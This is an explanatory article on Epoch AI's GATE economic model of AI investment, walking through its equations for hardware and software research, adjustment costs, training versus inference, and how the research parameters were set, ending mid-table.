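# Research compute and automated research in Epoch AI's GATE model

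## What GATE is and what it can be asked about automated research

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a computer simulation of how investment in artificial intelligence could change the world economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it on 21 March 2025 with an interactive web version. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in *GATE* and call it an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics, where such models join a physical model of the climate to a model of production and saving. GATE joins a model of AI development to a model of the economy, and each supplies inputs to the other.

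Ege Erdil started the project and built the early prototype. Andrei Potlogea, a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic model, Anson Ho worked on the parameter values, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated. Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett are the other core contributors. They wrote for two groups who seldom use each other's tools. Economists would get an account of the engineering that makes AI systems more capable, in a form they could add to their own models. AI researchers, many of whom forecast progress from computing power, would get the economics that such forecasts tend to skip: who pays for the chips, how investment responds to expected returns, and why building capacity quickly is so expensive. In the launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI also hopes that explicit assumptions will make the debate over AI and growth more transparent.

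### From a dollar to an automated task

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns investment into computing power. The automation module determines which tasks AI can do with that computing power. The macroeconomic module combines the work of AI with human labour and ordinary capital to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

A million dollars spent on AI chips at the start of 2025 would buy about 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) a year. Erdil and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 chip as their benchmark, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. This estimate excludes power, cooling, buildings and the premium for rapid expansion.

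How much those operations can accomplish depends on the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, each chip can do twice as much work. GATE represents this with a number called software efficiency, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by the usable stock of physical computation. The product is *effective compute*, the model's main measure of AI resources. The paper cites some evidence for such efficiency gains, from studies of image-recognition and language models in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 to 16 months.

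Better hardware benefits only chips bought afterward, whereas better software benefits every chip already installed. Ben Golub, an economist whom Epoch invited to review the paper, wrote that to his knowledge no earlier economic model had captured this difference. The difference also makes automated research interesting, because a laboratory that finds a better algorithm gains effective compute without waiting for new chips.

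GATE represents all algorithmic progress with one number, software efficiency, and Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out differences between innovations. An innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small network and a factor of ten for a huge one. Some advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new ones possible.

Effective compute then goes to either training or inference. In training, an AI model learns from data and stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. This happens once, and the weights can then run in any number of copies. Inference means running the trained model, which takes computation every time. Within limits, one can substitute for the other, because a model that "thinks" for longer can solve harder problems. In an example from the paper, 100 times as much inference compute lets a model trained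 with 10³⁰ FLOP perform like one trained with 10³¹. Beyond a few orders of magnitude, extra inference no longer makes up for less training, and harder tasks need a bigger training run.

The automation module orders all the work in the economy by how much computation an AI needs to learn it. At the default settings, AI can do roughly a tenth of this work at the start. The share begins to climb once training passes about 3 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP and reaches 100 percent at about 3 × 10³⁶. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵, far below both levels. The model doesn't name the tasks, and Epoch takes no position on whether bookkeeping is automated before bricklaying. The model also has no separate treatment of physical work that would need robots.

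Once AI can do a task, inference becomes labour. GATE counts "digital workers", each equal to one person doing that task. Epoch AI, in its documentation for the model, puts the easiest task at 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year per worker, a figure loosely based on early software for reading printed characters. The hardest stands at 10²⁴, an estimate that starts from the human brain. On those defaults, the million dollars' worth of chips could replace a billion people at the easiest task or one person at the hardest. If software efficiency doubled, the same chips would replace two people at the hardest task. (This is arithmetic from the default settings and not a result that Epoch reports. It also assumes that someone has already trained a model able to do the task.)

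A billion extra character-readers would add little to world output in GATE because its tasks are complements. Each task needs the others, and the scarce ones limit the total. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is always below 1 in GATE. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, at a setting close to the default, giving a third of all tasks unlimited labour and leaving the rest unchanged raises total output by a factor of only 2.25. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is usually what Epoch's writers mean by a "bottleneck".

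Automation still raises output, by default in two ways. The automated task gets far more labour than before, and the people who used to do it move immediately to tasks that AI cannot yet do. Users could also choose the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes task. Some of the extra output goes into chips and research, allowing further automation.

### One planner for the whole economy

In GATE, a single imagined decision-maker, the social planner, decides how the entire world divides each year's output among household consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training and inference, and people among tasks. The planner makes these choices to maximise the welfare that an average household gets from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. By default,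 the planner knows in advance how much computation it takes to automate each task.

Erdil and colleagues use a fictional planner to avoid guessing how many AI companies will compete or who will own their ideas. Golub considers this a reasonable starting point. He points out that with sufficiently complete markets, a market economy would make the same choices as the planner, except where research benefits people who did not pay for it. This exception matters here because software research produces many such spillovers. GATE can optionally lower the return on research to reflect that companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries. But Golub is not sure that real companies do too little research, because they also do not bear the full risks of AI.

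A GATE run therefore shows how much software research would be worth paying for if the model's assumptions held, not how much companies will actually spend. The model has no rival laboratories, and no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

### The question about automated research

"Automated research" can mean AI doing any kind of science. GATE excludes most of that. It holds general productivity constant, so it does not model AI that invents better drugs or batteries. Erdil and colleagues accept that the omission may make their growth estimates too low. They left such research out partly because, at many settings, including it would make growth hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, and this would make the planner's problem very hard to handle.

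GATE includes research on both AI hardware and AI software. The narrower question concerns software research, which looks for better training methods, better model designs and better uses of data. GATE models this research with semi-endogenous growth theory, following work that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Growth is endogenous when it comes from resources that people choose to put into research, rather than from outside the model. The "semi" reflects a second assumption, that ideas become harder to find because researchers pick the easy improvements first. A constant research effort then yields smaller and smaller percentage gains, and a constant rate of progress requires effort that keeps growing.

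Suppose AI systems do the software research while the stock of chips is fixed, or grows only as fast as new factories allow. The paper cites a range of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a chip plant's construction to its first production. Each software improvement makes the AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, which adds to the research effort. The question is whether that effort grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. If the two balance, software efficiency keeps rising by the same percentage every year. If the effort grows faster than that, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If it grows more slowly, progress slows until more chips arrive.

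People often call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, state in a note that GATE does not allow the kind that popular accounts describe, in which AI improves very fast while the rest of the economy barely changes. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, in their example more than 1,000 percent a year. This is because the input to software research in GATE is money, so better software helps research only indirectly. It automates more tasks, the economy produces more, and the planner spends some of the extra output on research. GATE does not directly represent an AI system working on its own successor.

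It also matters what exactly research might run short of, because "bottleneck" covers at least three different shortages.

A laboratory may have good ideas and people who could pursue them, but too little money. GATE represents this constraint directly, since its research input is total spending, which the planner can raise.

Research may be limited by a shortage of researchers, since doubling the payroll does not double the number of people who can design a new training method, at least not quickly. AI researchers would relieve this shortage, which is the main reason for hopes about automated research. GATE does not count researchers, human or artificial. Erdil and colleagues use spending as a proxy for both, and suggest that anyone who expects human limits to persist should lower the exponent that governs how strongly spending speeds up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher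 who also reviewed the paper for Epoch, was left unsure how the model handles AI systems that get faster and more capable and so speed up research.

The laboratory may instead lack computing power for experiments. Most ideas about training methods need a trial on real chips, and a million artificial researchers sharing one fixed cluster would spend much of their time waiting to use it. Adding researchers would lengthen the wait, and a bigger budget would not shorten it if no chips were for sale. GATE divides all effective compute between training and inference and sets none aside for experiments, an omission that Greenblatt noticed.

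A claim that GATE "accounts for research bottlenecks" is therefore fair for money, doubtful for researchers and wrong for experiments.

### Reading the outputs without the playground

Epoch AI calls GATE's predictions "conditional forecasts" and warns that they are not its own forecasts. The predictions follow if the equations and parameter values are right and if AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Epoch recommends the model for broad qualitative patterns and describes the numbers as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

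With the default settings, the planner puts about 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion, into AI in the first simulated year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho consider the default growth rate for 2027 extremely unlikely. The end of a run is also unreliable. Once AI can do every task, the planner stops training because further training adds nothing in GATE, but in reality there could be valuable work beyond what any human can do. Epoch built the model to study the period between the opening years and full automation.

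Some odd results may be errors. The model is too complex to solve exactly, so a program searches for the planner's best choices by gradient descent, which means making small changes for as long as they improve the result. At some settings this search goes wrong. An earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation recommended checking for this by changing a parameter slightly and seeing whether the result changes a lot.

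Even the qualitative patterns can be trusted only where GATE contains the mechanism in question. A run can show how rising research budgets interact with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But GATE does not model what happens when there are too few chips for experiments, so a smooth software curve is not evidence that there will be enough.

The nudge test is also harder to do now. At launch, Epoch offered a playground where visitors could change the settings and see new curves. The page at that address now holds only the documentation, and the playground appears only in the credits, as an "interactive sandbox" with the names of the people who built it. There is no explanation for the change on the page. It still includes the equations and default values, which are enough to work through the software equation by hand or in a short script, but a full run would also require rebuilding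 the planner's optimiser. Anyone who wants to check an old claim based on the playground will need the exact settings behind it, and preferably a saved copy of the output.

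## From investment to effective compute, step by step

Each year the planner in GATE has one sum to spend, the output of the world economy. With Y for that output, equation 24 of *GATE* comes to this:

consumption + ordinary investment + M + Rₕ + Rₛ ≤ Y

M is the money spent on chips, Rₕ the money spent on hardware research and Rₛ the money spent on software research. (The paper uses versions of the letter I for all three, which are easy to mix up.) Only M adds computation directly. Rₕ increases how much computation the next dollar spent on chips buys, and Rₛ increases how much effective compute each operation provides.

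### Research dollars

GATE uses one equation for both kinds of research, with different constants for each (equation 4):

(dH/dt) / H = θₕ · H^(−φₕ) · Rₕ^(λₕ)

(dS/dt) / S = θₛ · S^(−φₛ) · Rₛ^(λₛ)

H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that one dollar of new hardware buys, and it starts at 10¹⁸. S is software efficiency, and it starts at 1. The left side of each line is a growth rate, so a value of 0.7 means efficiency is rising at 70 percent a year. Multiplying H by S gives the effective FLOP per year that a dollar buys, before any extra cost for buying quickly.

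The exponent λ determines how strongly money speeds up progress. If λ were 0.5, doubling the research budget would multiply the growth rate by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A value below 1 means diminishing returns, which economists call "stepping on toes". These can arise when two teams chase the same idea, or when some of the extra money goes into higher salaries for the same people.

A positive fishing-out exponent φ instead slows efficiency growth as efficiency rises. At φ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 1.41. If a laboratory's budget stayed constant, its growth rate would fall to a quarter of the starting level once efficiency had risen 16-fold. A negative φ would mean that old discoveries make new ones easier, but the ranges Epoch offered users include only positive values.

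The last constant, θ, is a scaling factor. Epoch chose it so that the equation reproduces the estimated rate of progress at the start of 2025, given the starting budget. The next section covers where that rate and the two exponents come from.

Progress stays steady only if λ times the growth rate of research spending equals φ times the growth rate of efficiency. If λ and φ are equal, the research budget must double every time efficiency doubles. If λ is larger than φ, the budget can grow more slowly than efficiency.

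Nothing else appears on the right-hand side, not even the number of chips, so a world with a thousand times as much computing power but the same research budget would make software progress at the same rate.

### Slowing down before the ceiling

Equation 4 alone sets no upper limit on efficiency, which would keep rising, though more and more slowly on a fixed budget. Hardware efficiency does have a limit, because physics restricts how little energy a computation can use. The argument for software is looser. Many standard algorithms already match a proven lower limit on how their running time grows with problem size, and *GATE* takes this as a sign that the efficiency of AI algorithms is limited too.

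The model therefore multiplies each growth rate by a brake, Λ (equations 5 and 6). For software it is:

Λₛ = (log Sᵐᵃˣ − log S) / (log Sᵐᵃˣ − log S(0))

Λ uses a logarithmic scale, so it is the share of tenfold steps remaining before the ceiling. The default software ceiling of 10,000 allows four steps. Λ therefore reduces the growth rate to 75 percent of what it would otherwise be after a tenfold gain, 50 percent after a hundredfold gain and 25 percent after a thousandfold gain. Hardware has five steps by default, from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, and each step lowers Λ by 0.2.

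So the brake slows software progress from the first day, even when the ceiling is far off. If the growth rate would otherwise stay constant, solving equation 5 by hand shows that the ceiling makes the first hundredfold gain in software take 39 percent longer and the next tenfold gain nearly three times as long. Fishing-out slows growth further. With φ at 0.5 and a constant budget, a hundredfold gain would cut the growth rate to a tenth of its original value, and the brake would halve that to a twentieth.

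### Paying extra for speed

The planner can also buy more chips. At the scale of one data centre, twice the money buys about twice the computation. At the scale of the world it doesn't, because somebody has to build the factories, the lithography machines that print the circuits, the packaging lines and the supplies of specialised chemicals. GATE puts all of this into an adjustment cost (equation 7):

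M = Q / (χ · a · H) × [ (1 + a · V · H / Q)^χ − 1 ]

Q is the stock of physical computation in FLOP per year. M is what the planner pays for new chips, and V is what those chips would have cost at the ordinary price. The chips add V · H of computation, and V · H / Q is that addition as a fraction of the existing stock.

The exponent χ sets how steeply the cost rises. When χ is 1, M equals V and there is no penalty. When χ is 2, the equation is the quadratic formula that GATE uses for ordinary capital such as buildings. The default for chips is 4. Epoch AI justifies a value above 2 by the difficulty of expanding the chip supply chain, but gives no measurement that supports 4 in particular.

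The timescale a is 2 years by default, roughly the time from the start of a chip plant's construction to its first production. The extra cost becomes serious when the stock grows at the reciprocal of a, 50 percent a year. Differentiating equation 7 shows that one more dollar's worth of chips costs about $1.73 when the stock is growing by 10 percent a year, $8 at 50 percent, and $27 at 100 percent.

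One explanatory line in Epoch's parameter list does not match Equation 7. Its example assumes a timescale of one year, quadratic costs and a planner who spends an amount equal to the whole stock in a year. The line gives the loss to adjustment costs as around 70 percent, but the equation gives about 27 percent. Epoch may have swapped the share lost with the share that becomes chips, which is roughly 73 percent.

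### One year of hardware expansion

To see what a given budget buys, it helps to turn the equation around and solve for the expansion:

V · H / Q = [ (1 + χ · a · M · H / Q)^(1/χ) − 1 ] / a

Take a stock of 10²⁸ FLOP per year, spending of $200 billion, hardware efficiency of 10¹⁸ and the defaults of 4 and 2 years. At the ordinary price, $200 billion would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, 20 times the existing stock. Putting 20 into the formula gives 1 + 4 × 2 × 20 = 161. The fourth root of 161 is about 3.56. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 leaves 1.28, so the stock grows by about 128 percent before depreciation. Doubling the spending to $400 billion raises this only to about 162 percent. (Both figures are arithmetic from the paper's equation and defaults. Epoch does not report them.)

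The penalty looks even larger in dollars. The first $200 billion buys chips that would ordinarily cost $12.8 billion, and the second $200 billion buys another $3.4 billion's worth.

These results depend heavily on the assumed starting stock, because the same $200 billion adds a much smaller percentage to a larger stock. *GATE* lists no starting value for Q, so the 10²⁸ comes from another entry, the computation available for running AI systems at the start of 2025. Epoch began with two estimates of what all the world's AI hardware could perform, about 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, and lowered the figure to 10²⁸ because AI developers could not in practice use all of that capacity.

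| Starting stock (FLOP per year) | Growth from $200 billion | Growth from $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 128% | 162% |
| 10²⁹ | 52% | 70% |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 29% | 42% |

All six figures are hand calculations from equation 7, before depreciation. The first row combines a spending estimate that Epoch used in full with a stock that it reduced by a factor of ten or more. That mismatch is why the $200 billion would buy 20 times the stock at ordinary prices, and it explains much of the penalty.

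Growth also depends on the two cost parameters, the exponent and the timescale. Epoch treats exponents from 3 to 5 as plausible. With the smaller stock and $200 billion, an exponent of 3 gives growth of about 197 percent and an exponent of 5 gives 94 percent. A timescale of 1 year gives 200 percent, and one of 4 years gives 81 percent. Anyone who cites a GATE result about how fast hardware can expand ought to state the stock, exponent and timescale too.

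The equation sets no hard limit on how fast the planner can expand, provided it pays enough. The model also does not track electricity supply or chip-making capacity separately, although *GATE* lists both among the constraints that a later version might add.

### Wear and heat

Chips also fail and go out of date. GATE removes a fixed share of the stock each year (equation 8):

dQ/dt = V · H − δ · Q

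The depreciation rate δ is 30 percent a year, based on failures among the graphics chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the worked example, the stock grows by about 98 percent after depreciation, to 1.98 × 10²⁸ FLOP per year. With an investment of $400 billion, it reaches 2.32 × 10²⁸. With the largest starting stock in the table, an investment of $200 billion does not quite replace the chips that wear out.

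Just to hold the smaller stock constant, the planner has to replace $3 billion worth of chips every year, which costs about $6.9 billion under equation 7.

The heat limit comes next, and for many years it does almost nothing. Present-day chips turn the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much of it without warming. GATE converts the physical stock into a usable stock (equations 9 and 10):

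usable Q = Q / (1 + Q / Cₗ)

Cₗ is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Epoch calculated this figure by assuming that computation could use up to 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off in a year and that chips could become as energy-efficient as present technology allows. When the physical stock is far below Cₗ, nearly all of it is usable. When the physical stock equals Cₗ, half of it is usable. The usable stock cannot exceed Cₗ, however much hardware is added.

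This limit reduces a stock of 10²⁸ by one part in 20 billion. Getting near the limit would be expensive. Even with hardware efficiency at its ceiling of 10²³, a stock of 2 × 10³⁸ would cost $2,000 trillion at ordinary prices, about 18 times the world's annual output at the start of the simulation. In the years when AI is taking over its first tasks, the hardware constraint that matters is the adjustment cost.

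### How the pieces combine

Effective compute, C, is the usable stock multiplied by software efficiency. As long as the heat limit is far away, it changes according to equation 12:

dC/dt = C · (dS/dt) / S − δ · C + V · H · S

The first term is the gain from better software, the second is the loss from failing and ageing chips, and the third is what the new chips add.

In the equation, software growth multiplies all of C, including the part from old chips, while hardware gains appear only as H in the last term, next to the new purchases V.

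The worked example shows how much this matters. Without any efficiency gain, $200 billion takes effective compute from 10²⁸ to 1.98 × 10²⁸ in a year. If software efficiency doubles at the start of the year, the result is 3.96 × 10²⁸, twice as much. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, the result is only 2.32 × 10²⁸, or 17 percent more. (These are again hand calculations, and they leave out the cost of the research.)

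Doubling hardware efficiency has the same effect as doubling spending because M and H appear only as a product when equation 7 is rearranged. This seems to undervalue hardware research. If a factory switched to a chip that was twice as fast and sold the same number at the same price, it would deliver twice as much new computation. In GATE, doubling hardware efficiency raises the year's additions by only 26 percent, because the adjustment cost depends on how fast total computation grows, whether the growth comes from more chips or better ones.

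Software gains take effect without any chips being replaced, but this advantage over better hardware shrinks as the stock turns over. With depreciation at 30 percent a year, only about a third of today's chips are left after three years, and everything bought in the meantime has the newer design.

In most years the planner pays for both. If software efficiency rises by 70 percent, the default starting rate, during the year of the worked example, effective compute ends the year at 1.98 × 1.7, or about 3.4 times its initial level. A spreadsheet version of the model should multiply the two factors like this. Adding the three terms of equation 12 once, with their values at the start of the year, gives 2.7 times, because it misses the software gain on chips that arrive during the year.

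### Training or running

Effective compute has two uses, and training is the simpler one to write down. GATE assumes a single training run that goes on for the whole simulation (equation 1):

dCₜ/dt = D

Cₜ is the size of the training run so far, in effective FLOP, and D is the effective compute that the planner gives to training each year. GATE treats training as one continuous run, whereas real laboratories train one model after another. Epoch AI defends this simplification by arguing that training budgets have grown exponentially, so the latest additions make up most of the total. Better algorithms increase the effective compute added this year but don't change the amount already accumulated.

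The other use is inference. The paper's illustration is a chess program, which plays better when it has time to look further ahead. Language models can produce many candidate answers and keep the best one, an approach that works particularly well when a computer can check the answers automatically. In GATE such methods stretch the largest training run (equation 2):

reach = Cₜ × ι^(1/m)

Here m is 2, and ι is the factor by which inference can increase. By default, ι is at most 100,000. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so inference can make a model behave as if its training run had been up to about 316 times larger.

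The default threshold for new automation is about 3 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, which includes this help, so a training run of roughly 10²⁸ FLOP is enough to reach it. That run is about 200 times the size of the starting run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would take a stock of 10²⁸ FLOP per year a full year if the stock were used only for training.

The stretch is expensive for the tasks that need it and free for all the others. GATE works out how much inference a digital worker uses on each task (equation 15):

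inference per worker = max(1, training the task calls for / Cₜ)^m × minimum for that task

If the training run is already big enough for the task, the first factor is 1 and the worker needs only the minimum compute. If the run is ten times too small, the worker needs 100 times the minimum. For the task exactly halfway along GATE's scale of difficulty, the minimum is about 3 × 10¹⁹ effective FLOP a year. By this formula, a stock of 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year could run about 300 million workers on that task if the training run were big enough, or 3 million if it were ten times too small.

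Training takes the same amount of compute however many digital workers are run, while inference compute grows with their number. A planner who wants only a handful of workers for a hard task may do best to use a lot of inference compute on each. A planner who wants hundreds of millions will usually prefer a larger training run, because it reduces the inference compute that each worker needs for that task.

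The split is less realistic for very large training runs, because Equation 1 lets any number of chips work together on one run, while some steps in real training must follow one another. *GATE* cites 2024 work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who argue that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. A single measure of effective compute cannot represent this limit.

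### Two budgets and a missing entry

The planner faces a second budget besides the one for output. Equation 23 limits what it can do with computation:

D + inference on all automated tasks ≤ C

In GATE, software research uses dollars of world output but no computation. It has an entry in the output budget, Rₛ, and none in the compute budget.

Equation 4 doesn't include digital workers either, so they can speed up software progress only by raising output, part of which the planner may put into Rₛ. The equations determine whether this indirect loop can outpace hardware.

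Experiments use no chips in GATE. All of C stays available for serving customers and training the next big model, however much software research is going on, whereas in a real laboratory a chip that is running an experiment can do neither.

Rₛ could also be read as money that pays for rented chips as well as salaries. The chips would then have to come out of the compute budget, but equation 23 subtracts nothing for them. Users cannot fix this by setting aside a fixed share of C for experiments. That would leave less compute for training and inference without changing software efficiency, because equation 4 has no compute term.

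Chip shortages therefore don't affect software research directly. If the adjustment cost rose tenfold, hardware would become far more expensive, but a given research budget would still produce the same growth in software efficiency. A shortage could affect research only through its funding, by slowing the economy or changing how the planner divides output. Critics of how GATE treats automated research have focused mostly on this point, and addressing it requires changing the software equation as well as adding research to the compute budget.

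## Setting and checking the research defaults

Equation 4 needs four numbers to give a growth rate for each kind of research: the starting budget, the exponents λ and φ, and the scaling factor θ. The brake also needs a ceiling. Appendix D of *GATE* gives a default and a range for each, usually with a short argument, but in several places it gives two defaults for the same setting. Where it does, the table uses the one that matches Epoch's own arithmetic or, for the software ceiling, Epoch's documentation.

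| Setting | Hardware default (range) | Software default (range) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting research budget, per year | $100 billion ($10 billion to $1 trillion) | $5 billion ($1 billion to $25 billion) | Hardware: research spending of five companies. Software: a guess at the number of researchers and their pay |
| λ, returns to research spending | 0.14 (0.0625 to 1) | 0.14 (0.0625 to 1) | A chess program, adjusted for rising research costs |
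| φ, fishing-out exponent | 0.0769 (0.01 to 1) | 0.32 (0.1 to 1) | Estimated returns to research of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software |
| θ, scaling factor | 0.192 (0.001 to 1,000) | 0.0307 (0.001 to 1,000) | Solved from the other rows |
| Starting growth, per year | 27.5% (doubling every 2 to 3 years) | 70% (doubling every 8 months to 2 years) | Chip price trends; studies of vision and language models |
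| Starting efficiency | 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar (10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹) | 1 | Hardware: the H100 chip. Software: by definition |
| Ceiling | 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar (10²¹ to 10²⁵) | 10,000 (50 to 10⁸) | Hardware: energy limits. Software: three rough arguments |

For the hardware budget, Epoch looked up what five companies spent on research in 2022. Intel spent $17.5 billion, TSMC, Nvidia and AMD spent roughly $5 billion each, and ASML spent $3.4 billion. Epoch then assumed that about 100 companies do serious hardware research and that their budgets follow a pattern: the second company spends half as much as the first, the third spends a third as much as the first, and so on. The total is about $90 billion, which Epoch rounded up. The five known budgets make up only $37 billion of that, though they fit the pattern fairly well.

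The software budget is a rougher guess. About 20,000 different people wrote machine learning papers in 2019, so Epoch assumed that there are 50,000 researchers today and that each is paid $100,000. The budget covers salaries but not computing.

Epoch had better evidence for the starting growth of software. It cites several studies of halving times, including two on image recognition that found 16 and 9 months and one on language models that found 8 months. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, called the language-model study the most extensive analysis of its kind when it appeared in 2024. Epoch nevertheless used the slowest of the three figures, 16 months, because it reasoned that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on a narrow benchmark.

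The two growth rates follow different conventions. A doubling every 2.5 years comes to about 27.5 percent a year if growth compounds continuously, but a doubling every 16 months comes to about 70 percent only if growth compounds once a year. GATE runs in one-year steps by default, so 70 percent gives roughly the intended pace. If equation 4 is solved in continuous time, the matching rate is 52 percent, and using 0.7 makes software efficiency double in 12 months instead of 16.

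Epoch calls the software ceiling "highly speculative", and its three arguments give very different values. First, Epoch estimates the least computation that could train a good image classifier and concludes that present methods use about 10¹⁰ times as much. This estimate takes ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the number of data points, or one picture per category. Second, Epoch compares the computation needed to train a human-level AI, about 10³⁶ FLOP, with what a brain does in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would allow a 10¹²-fold gain. Third, Epoch notes that algorithms improved about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014 and supposes that they could do so again. The default is based on this third argument, the most cautious of the three.

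### From a chess program to λ and φ

Both values of λ come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who all later worked on GATE, studied its progress from 2013 to 2024 in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). A chess program plays better when it has more time per move, and the Stockfish project has measured how much better. The study treats a gain of about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of speed, so a new version that plays 99 points better on the same machine counts as twice as efficient.

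*GATE* reports that the study found a λ of around 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish. At 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 32 percent. But GATE's input is money, and some of any extra money goes to higher pay or less productive recruits. Epoch allows for this by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35, which gives 0.14. It cites no study for the 0.35.

At 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 10 percent, so that 70 percent a year becomes 77. To double the growth rate, the planner must spend about 140 times as much. The range that Epoch offers users changes this enormously. With λ at 1, twice the money is enough, and with λ at 0.0625 it takes 65,536 times as much. (All of these are calculations from equation 4.)

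The fishing-out exponent, φ, is calculated from the returns to research, which are λ divided by φ. Under steady progress, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so with returns of 1.25, increasing effort by 10 percent a year raises efficiency by 12.5 percent a year. Epoch took 1.25 from the same 2024 study as a typical figure for software and divided λ = 0.4 by it to get φ = 0.32. For hardware it used returns of 5.2, which Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 from the prices and performance of graphics chips.

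In both cases Epoch divided the labour exponent, 0.4, by the returns to get φ, although the λ in the equation is 0.14. The paper's defaults therefore imply returns to *money* of 0.44 for software and 1.8 for hardware. In Epoch AI's documentation, the returns are instead a setting, 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, and λ is still 0.14. That implies a φ of 0.112 for software and 0.027 for hardware, about a third of the values in the paper.

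For software, the paper's method makes sense if 1.25 describes the returns to labour. Making researchers more expensive should not change how quickly ideas run out, so φ should stay at 0.32 while λ falls. For hardware, the documentation seems closer to the source. It describes Davidson's 5.2 as the growth in computation per dollar divided by the growth in real dollars of research. If that estimate already measures research in dollars, λ should be the dollar version too.

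The choice of φ affects results within a year or two. Suppose software efficiency grows by 70 percent in the first year and the budget stays at $5 billion. In the second year, growth falls to 56 percent with the paper's φ and to 62 percent with the documentation's. Keeping growth at 70 percent would require multiplying the budget by about 5 with the paper's φ and by about 2.3 with the documentation's. These are hand calculations in one-year steps, with the default ceiling. The documentation also treats returns of 1 as the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress, and of the two versions of the software default, one is above 1 and the other is below. Anyone reporting a GATE result about software should therefore say which φ was used.

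### How firm are the estimates?

*GATE* says that it anchors "weakly" to the Stockfish figure. The 2024 study gives plenty of reasons for the adverb.

Data on research seldom allow separate estimates of λ and φ. If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, exponents of 0.4 and 0.32 fit the data as well as 0.8 and 0.64, because only the ratio of the exponents affects the fit. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (the correlation is 0.974) that the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for distinguishing the exponents as 3 independent observations would.

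Their best fit for λ in that case was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers did nothing for productivity. They concluded that the data are only weak evidence for any link between the number of researchers and productivity. Most people would expect research to affect productivity, but that belief has to rest on other evidence.

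The study could fit its model directly to the data on Stockfish, which are better than the data on other software. For most of the other kinds of software it covers, the data were so sparse that it had to combine them with prior assumptions. Epoch AI summarises the resulting estimates of returns as between 0.5 and 3.

It is also hard to know what to count as research effort. For a chess program, one could count only the people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster. Estimated returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so counting the narrow group makes them lower. A narrow count can also miss people whose ideas came from outside the group. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when it adopted neural networks, and many of the people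 who had developed neural networks were not chess programmers.

Erdil and colleagues note that such counts can also miss experiments as an input. If programmers had more computing power for experiments each year, an estimate based on headcount alone would credit them with gains that came partly from the added computing power. Erdil and colleagues offer no solution to these measurement problems, which they consider largely intractable with current methods.

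GATE also has to extrapolate from chess to AI. Appendix D doesn't show that research on training methods responds to extra people as Stockfish did, and hardware research, with its factories and long production cycles, resembles Stockfish's development even less. Researchers at Epoch have not become more confident since. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote in November 2025 that the debate over runaway software progress rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and called for experiments to replace them.

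### Solving for θ

Once the other numbers are in place, θ follows from equation 4. Software efficiency starts at 1, so the fishing-out term is also 1 and drops out:

θₛ = 0.7 / (5 × 10⁹)^0.14 = 0.7 / 22.8 = 0.0307

This matches the default in *GATE*. The hardware version has an extra factor because hardware efficiency starts at 10¹⁸:

θₕ = 0.275 × (10¹⁸)^0.0769 / (10¹¹)^0.14 = 0.275 × 24.2 / 34.7 = 0.192

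This also matches. (The paper writes δ for θ in these two calculations, although δ is its symbol for depreciation everywhere else.)

θ therefore has to change whenever one of the other numbers does, and it is not separate evidence about research. If a user raises λ for software from 0.14 to 0.4 and leaves θ alone, efficiency starts out growing by about 23,000 percent a year. For hardware, combining the φ implied by the documentation with the θ from the paper gives starting growth of 218 percent instead of 27.5 percent. The documentation avoids this problem by listing the starting growth rate as a setting in place of θ.

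Calculating θ also helps settle which of the paper's conflicting defaults Epoch meant. A budget of $10 billion would give a θ of 0.0279, and a λ of 0.0625 would give a θ of 0.173.

| Setting | Values in *GATE* | Value that fits the calculation |
|---|---|---|
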